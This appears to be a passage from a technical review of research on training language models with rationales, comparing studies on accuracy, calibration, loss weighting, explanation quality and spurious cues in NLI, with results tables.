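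GPT-4o rated 359 of the 360 training rationales helpful, and a person overruled its one rejection. The rejected rationale concerned a review that called a media program so easy to use that the bundled alternative was unnecessary. The rationale treated "not needed" as a bad experience. GPT-4o's rejection was fair, since software can be unnecessary without being bad.

 GPT-4o's objection was fair, since software can be unnecessary without being bad.

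### Better calibration, even with lower accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then grouped the answers into ten confidence ranges, or bins, and calculated the expected calibration error:

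ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

On the five datasets where rationales helped calibration most, the average calibration error was 0.506 after label-only training and 0.059 after training with rationales. Calibration improved on 12 of the 18 datasets, but the model became less accurate on at least five of those 12.

Changes in accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated (0.97), partly because of how calibration error is calculated. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so any gain in accuracy at the same confidence reduces the error. But the fitted line predicts better calibration even when accuracy falls by up to about six points, which suggests that something besides accuracy improves calibration. Sampling ten different rationales may make the answers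 vary more, which would lower the model's confidence.

### Giving the label enough weight

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) found a way to train on rationales without losing accuracy. They built a Chinese collection of 252,507 rationales across 34 datasets and fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models on five tasks, including topic classification and reading comprehension. The table gives average scores.

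| Training | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate examples, shared loss ("Mix") | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate examples, separate losses ("Align") | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Models trained to write the rationale first also wrote it first at test time, while the others answered directly. Only Align beat label-only training at every size, by 3.6 points for the smallest model but by less than half a point for the other two.

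Training normally averages the loss over all tokens. If a label has 2 tokens and its rationale has 198, the label contributes only 1% of the terms. Align averages the two parts separately and adds them:

L = average loss on label tokens + average loss on rationale tokens

The 2018 model PredictAndExplain also weighted the two losses separately. Mix uses the same kinds of examples as Align, so the difference between them is good evidence that the weighting matters. The weighting may also have contributed to the harm in Zhu and colleagues' study. Blank tokens of the same length as a rationale did no harm there, but they are so easy to predict that they would soon stop competing with the label in the loss.

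Writing a rationale before answering did less harm in larger models. For Align-trained models, it lowered performance by 11.5 points at 0.5B and 3.7 at 32B. These models are also much weaker than 2026 reasoning models, which may not show the same losses.

### The quality of the explanations

Shi and colleagues created the training rationales by giving the model Hunyuan-turbo each example's correct label. These rationales were more complete and coherent than the ones it wrote without the label, which were brief and sometimes reached the wrong answer.

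A wrong label had the opposite effect. In one example, the model had to explain why "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" do not match. It generated a rationale in which the questions had the same intent but didn't match, because some contexts might need more precise wording. A filter that checks whether the rationale ends in the given label would keep this one. Shi and colleagues therefore corrected doubtful labels before generating the rationales.

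Eight worked examples in the prompt made the rationales longer and more alike. Written criteria for each label made the rationales more thorough but less varied, so only 20% of the examples used criteria.

Training on this collection produced good explanations on new tasks. Annotators judged a tuned 7B model's rationales comparable to Hunyuan-turbo's and better than an untuned 72B model's. But the models were given the correct answers to explain, so the test doesn't show how well they explain their own mistakes.

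*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on 19 datasets unlike the training data, covering NLI, fact-checking and errors in summaries. Training on more examples sometimes made the explanations worse. Human ratings of OLMo-7B's explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.643 after training on 128 e-SNLI examples per label, but 0.408 after training on the full dataset. T5-Large did not show this decline.

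Models that predicted labels better also tended to get better explanation scores. However, the automatic scorer judged each explanation against the correct label, so a model that defended a wrong prediction would score badly on both prediction and explanation. All the models learned to explain, so the study can't show whether explanations improved accuracy.

### Supplying explanations at test time

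Dhaini and colleagues tested human and generated explanations on e-SNLI and on HealthFC, a set of 750 health claims with medical evidence. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation. The ranges cover four generating models, each prompted with and without examples.

| Dataset and explanations | Small classifiers, fine-tuned | Language models, prompted |
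|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, human | +29.0 | +15.5 |
| e-SNLI, generated | +8.3 to +19.4 | −15.5 to −7.1 |
| HealthFC, human | +2.7 | −9.0 |
| HealthFC, generated | +3.7 to +7.0 | −7.6 to +5.2 |

On e-SNLI, generated explanations helped only the classifiers that had trained with them. The same mostly held on HealthFC, where generated explanations were also more useful than human ones. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that this is because HealthFC's explanations summarise evidence, while e-SNLI's give the logic behind a label.

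Human explanations did better than model-generated ones in the e-SNLI comparison. Only the models that generated explanations were told not to hint at the label, so the human advantage may come from such hints as well as from better reasoning.

### Verified explanations in a prompt

Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, used explanations to correct a model's recurring mistakes without training it. FLEx works as follows:

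1. Group the model's errors on a training set by similarity, and choose a typical one from each group.
2. Have a person explain the mistake, and revise the explanation until the model corrects its answer.
3. Have GPT-4o mini write 50 summaries of the explanations, and choose the one whose effect on the model's internal state is most like that of the explanations themselves.
4. Add that summary to the prompt for every new question.

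Between 4 and 11 explanations were enough. The researchers tested 11 Gemma and Qwen models on CounterBench (counterfactual reasoning), GSM8K and ReasonIF, which measures whether a reasoning trace follows an instruction. The table gives the average change in points compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

| Material summarised | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
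| Verified human explanations | +8.66 | +1.55 | +11.99 | +7.40 |
| Unverified GPT-4o mini explanations | −2.49 | −8.31 | −0.50 | −3.77 |
| Correct solutions only | +0.34 | −2.11 | −0.25 | −0.67 |

The paper gives the first mean as 8.95, which doesn't match its own three results.

Avsian and colleagues credit the quality of the verified explanations, but the top two rows differ in whether a human or a model wrote the explanations, as well as in whether they were verified. Testing unverified human explanations and verified model-written ones would separate the two effects. "Verified" means only that the explanation led the model to the right answer. An invalid explanation could pass, and so could one that simply stated the answer, although stating the answer would be little help on new questions.

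Summaries based on other models' errors also improved Qwen-7B's performance on CounterBench in nine of ten cases. All 11 summaries, including Qwen-7B's own, helped it on a different counterfactual benchmark, though by at most 2.4 points.

### Shifted data and spurious cues

Explanations might stop a model from relying on cues, such as the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction, because the model has to relate the hypothesis to the premise. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, fine-tuned models on e-SNLI and ANLI to write either a label alone or a label followed by an explanation. Since the label comes first, the explanation can't influence it at test time, so any gain from explanations must come from training.

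| Test set | T5-3B, labels only | T5-3B, explanations | BART-Large, labels only | BART-Large, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI Hard | 84.0 | 89.7 | 81.5 | 84.9 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 57.9 | 74.8 | 46.5 | 59.6 |
| Counterfactual NLI | 79.3 | 88.3 | 75.7 | 82.3 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| HANS, subsequence | 46.3 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 63.7 |
| HANS, constituent | 38.6 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 63.8 |

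SNLI Hard contains items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. In Counterfactual NLI, people edited a sentence to change the correct label, so a model that relies on the unchanged words will fail. The gains on these two sets are good evidence that explanations made models rely less on some cues. In the last two HANS sets, the hypothesis is a run of words or a complete clause from the premise. Explanations greatly helped BART-Large there but made T5-3B worse, so they don't reliably remove every shortcut.

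Kavumba and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. Without the premise, a model that gave only labels scored 63.7%, while one that also wrote explanations scored 33.1%, about chance. The lower score may mean that the explaining model ignored the cues, but a model that gave the same label every time would also score about a third.

They also found that training on random words in place of explanations reduced accuracy to 0%, and took this as a sign that the models did not rely on superficial cues. But always giving the same answer would score above 0%, so the models had probably stopped producing usable labels. The small maze models, by contrast, learned well from deliberately mismatched traces.

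Finally, they measured the association between a hypothesis word w and a label l:

PPMI(w, l) = max(log [p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l))], 0)

The association score for "frowning" and "contradiction" fell from 0.1 to about 0 when the training outputs included explanations. But adding explanations doesn't change how often the word appears with the label in the data, so the drop probably comes from the calculation, perhaps from smoothing the counts over many more output words.

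Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit on new tasks shrinks as model size increases. They trained models on every task except the one they tested. Averaged over four tasks, Align beat label-only training by 8.1 points at 0.5B, 4.2 at 1.8B and 1.1 at 7B. Label-only training alone added 11.2 points for the 7B model, so most of its improvement didn't require rationales.

### Could a template become a cue?

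A model that reads explanations at test time can use their templates as cues, as the classifiers in NILE and FLamE may have done. Yao and colleagues saw accuracy drop when explanations were missing, which is consistent with such reliance.

If the model writes the explanation before the label, it can use the shortcut to choose the explanation. The word "sleeping" could prompt it to write "cannot be X and Y at the same time", and that template would then lead it to answer "contradiction". The output would look like reasoning, but the original cue would still have determined the answer.

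When the label comes before the explanation, the model can't use the template to choose the label. Templates could still affect training, because a word that predicts the label also predicts the label's template. Learning the template would then reinforce the model's reliance on that word, while learning the rest of the explanation might weaken it, because the rest depends on both sentences.

The experiment proposed for FLamE, which varies cue and content separately, could test this if researchers also measured accuracy on shifted data. If the templates alone improved accuracy on SNLI but not on Counterfactual NLI, they would be acting as a cue.

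### Conditions and outcomes

Changes are in percentage points, compared with no rationales.

| Task | Source of rationales | Verification | Rationale at test time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (Yao and colleagues) | Crowd workers | None by the researchers | Supplied, after training with them | +18.3 on CoS-E, +41.7 on ECQA, probably with leakage |
| Same | Same | Same | Model writes it | −4.9 and −5.9 |
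| e-SNLI (Yao and colleagues) | Crowd workers | None by the researchers | Supplied, without training on them | −23.1 |
| Arithmetic (Zhu and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | Correct answer | Model writes it first | More than +40 on all four datasets |
| 18 datasets, including arithmetic (Zhu and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | Correct answer | Model writes it first | Accuracy fell on 11, calibration improved on 12 |
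| Chinese language understanding (Shi and colleagues) | Hunyuan-turbo, given the label | Labels checked, final answers matched | None, with separate losses in training | +0.3 to +3.6 |
| Same | Same | Same | Model writes it first | About −4 to −12 |
| e-SNLI (Dhaini and colleagues) | Four language models | None | Supplied | +8 to +19 for trained classifiers, −16 to −7 for prompted models |
| Health claims (Dhaini and colleagues) | Four language models | None | Supplied | +4 to +7 for trained classifiers, −8 to +5 for prompted models |
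| Counterfactuals, arithmetic and instructions (Avsian and colleagues) | People | Explanation corrected the model's answer | Summary in the prompt, no training | +1.6 to +12.0 |
| Same | GPT-4o mini | None | Same | −8.3 to −0.5 |
| Difficult NLI sets (Kavumba and colleagues) | People | None by the researchers | Model writes it after the label | Gains on most sets, mixed results on HANS |
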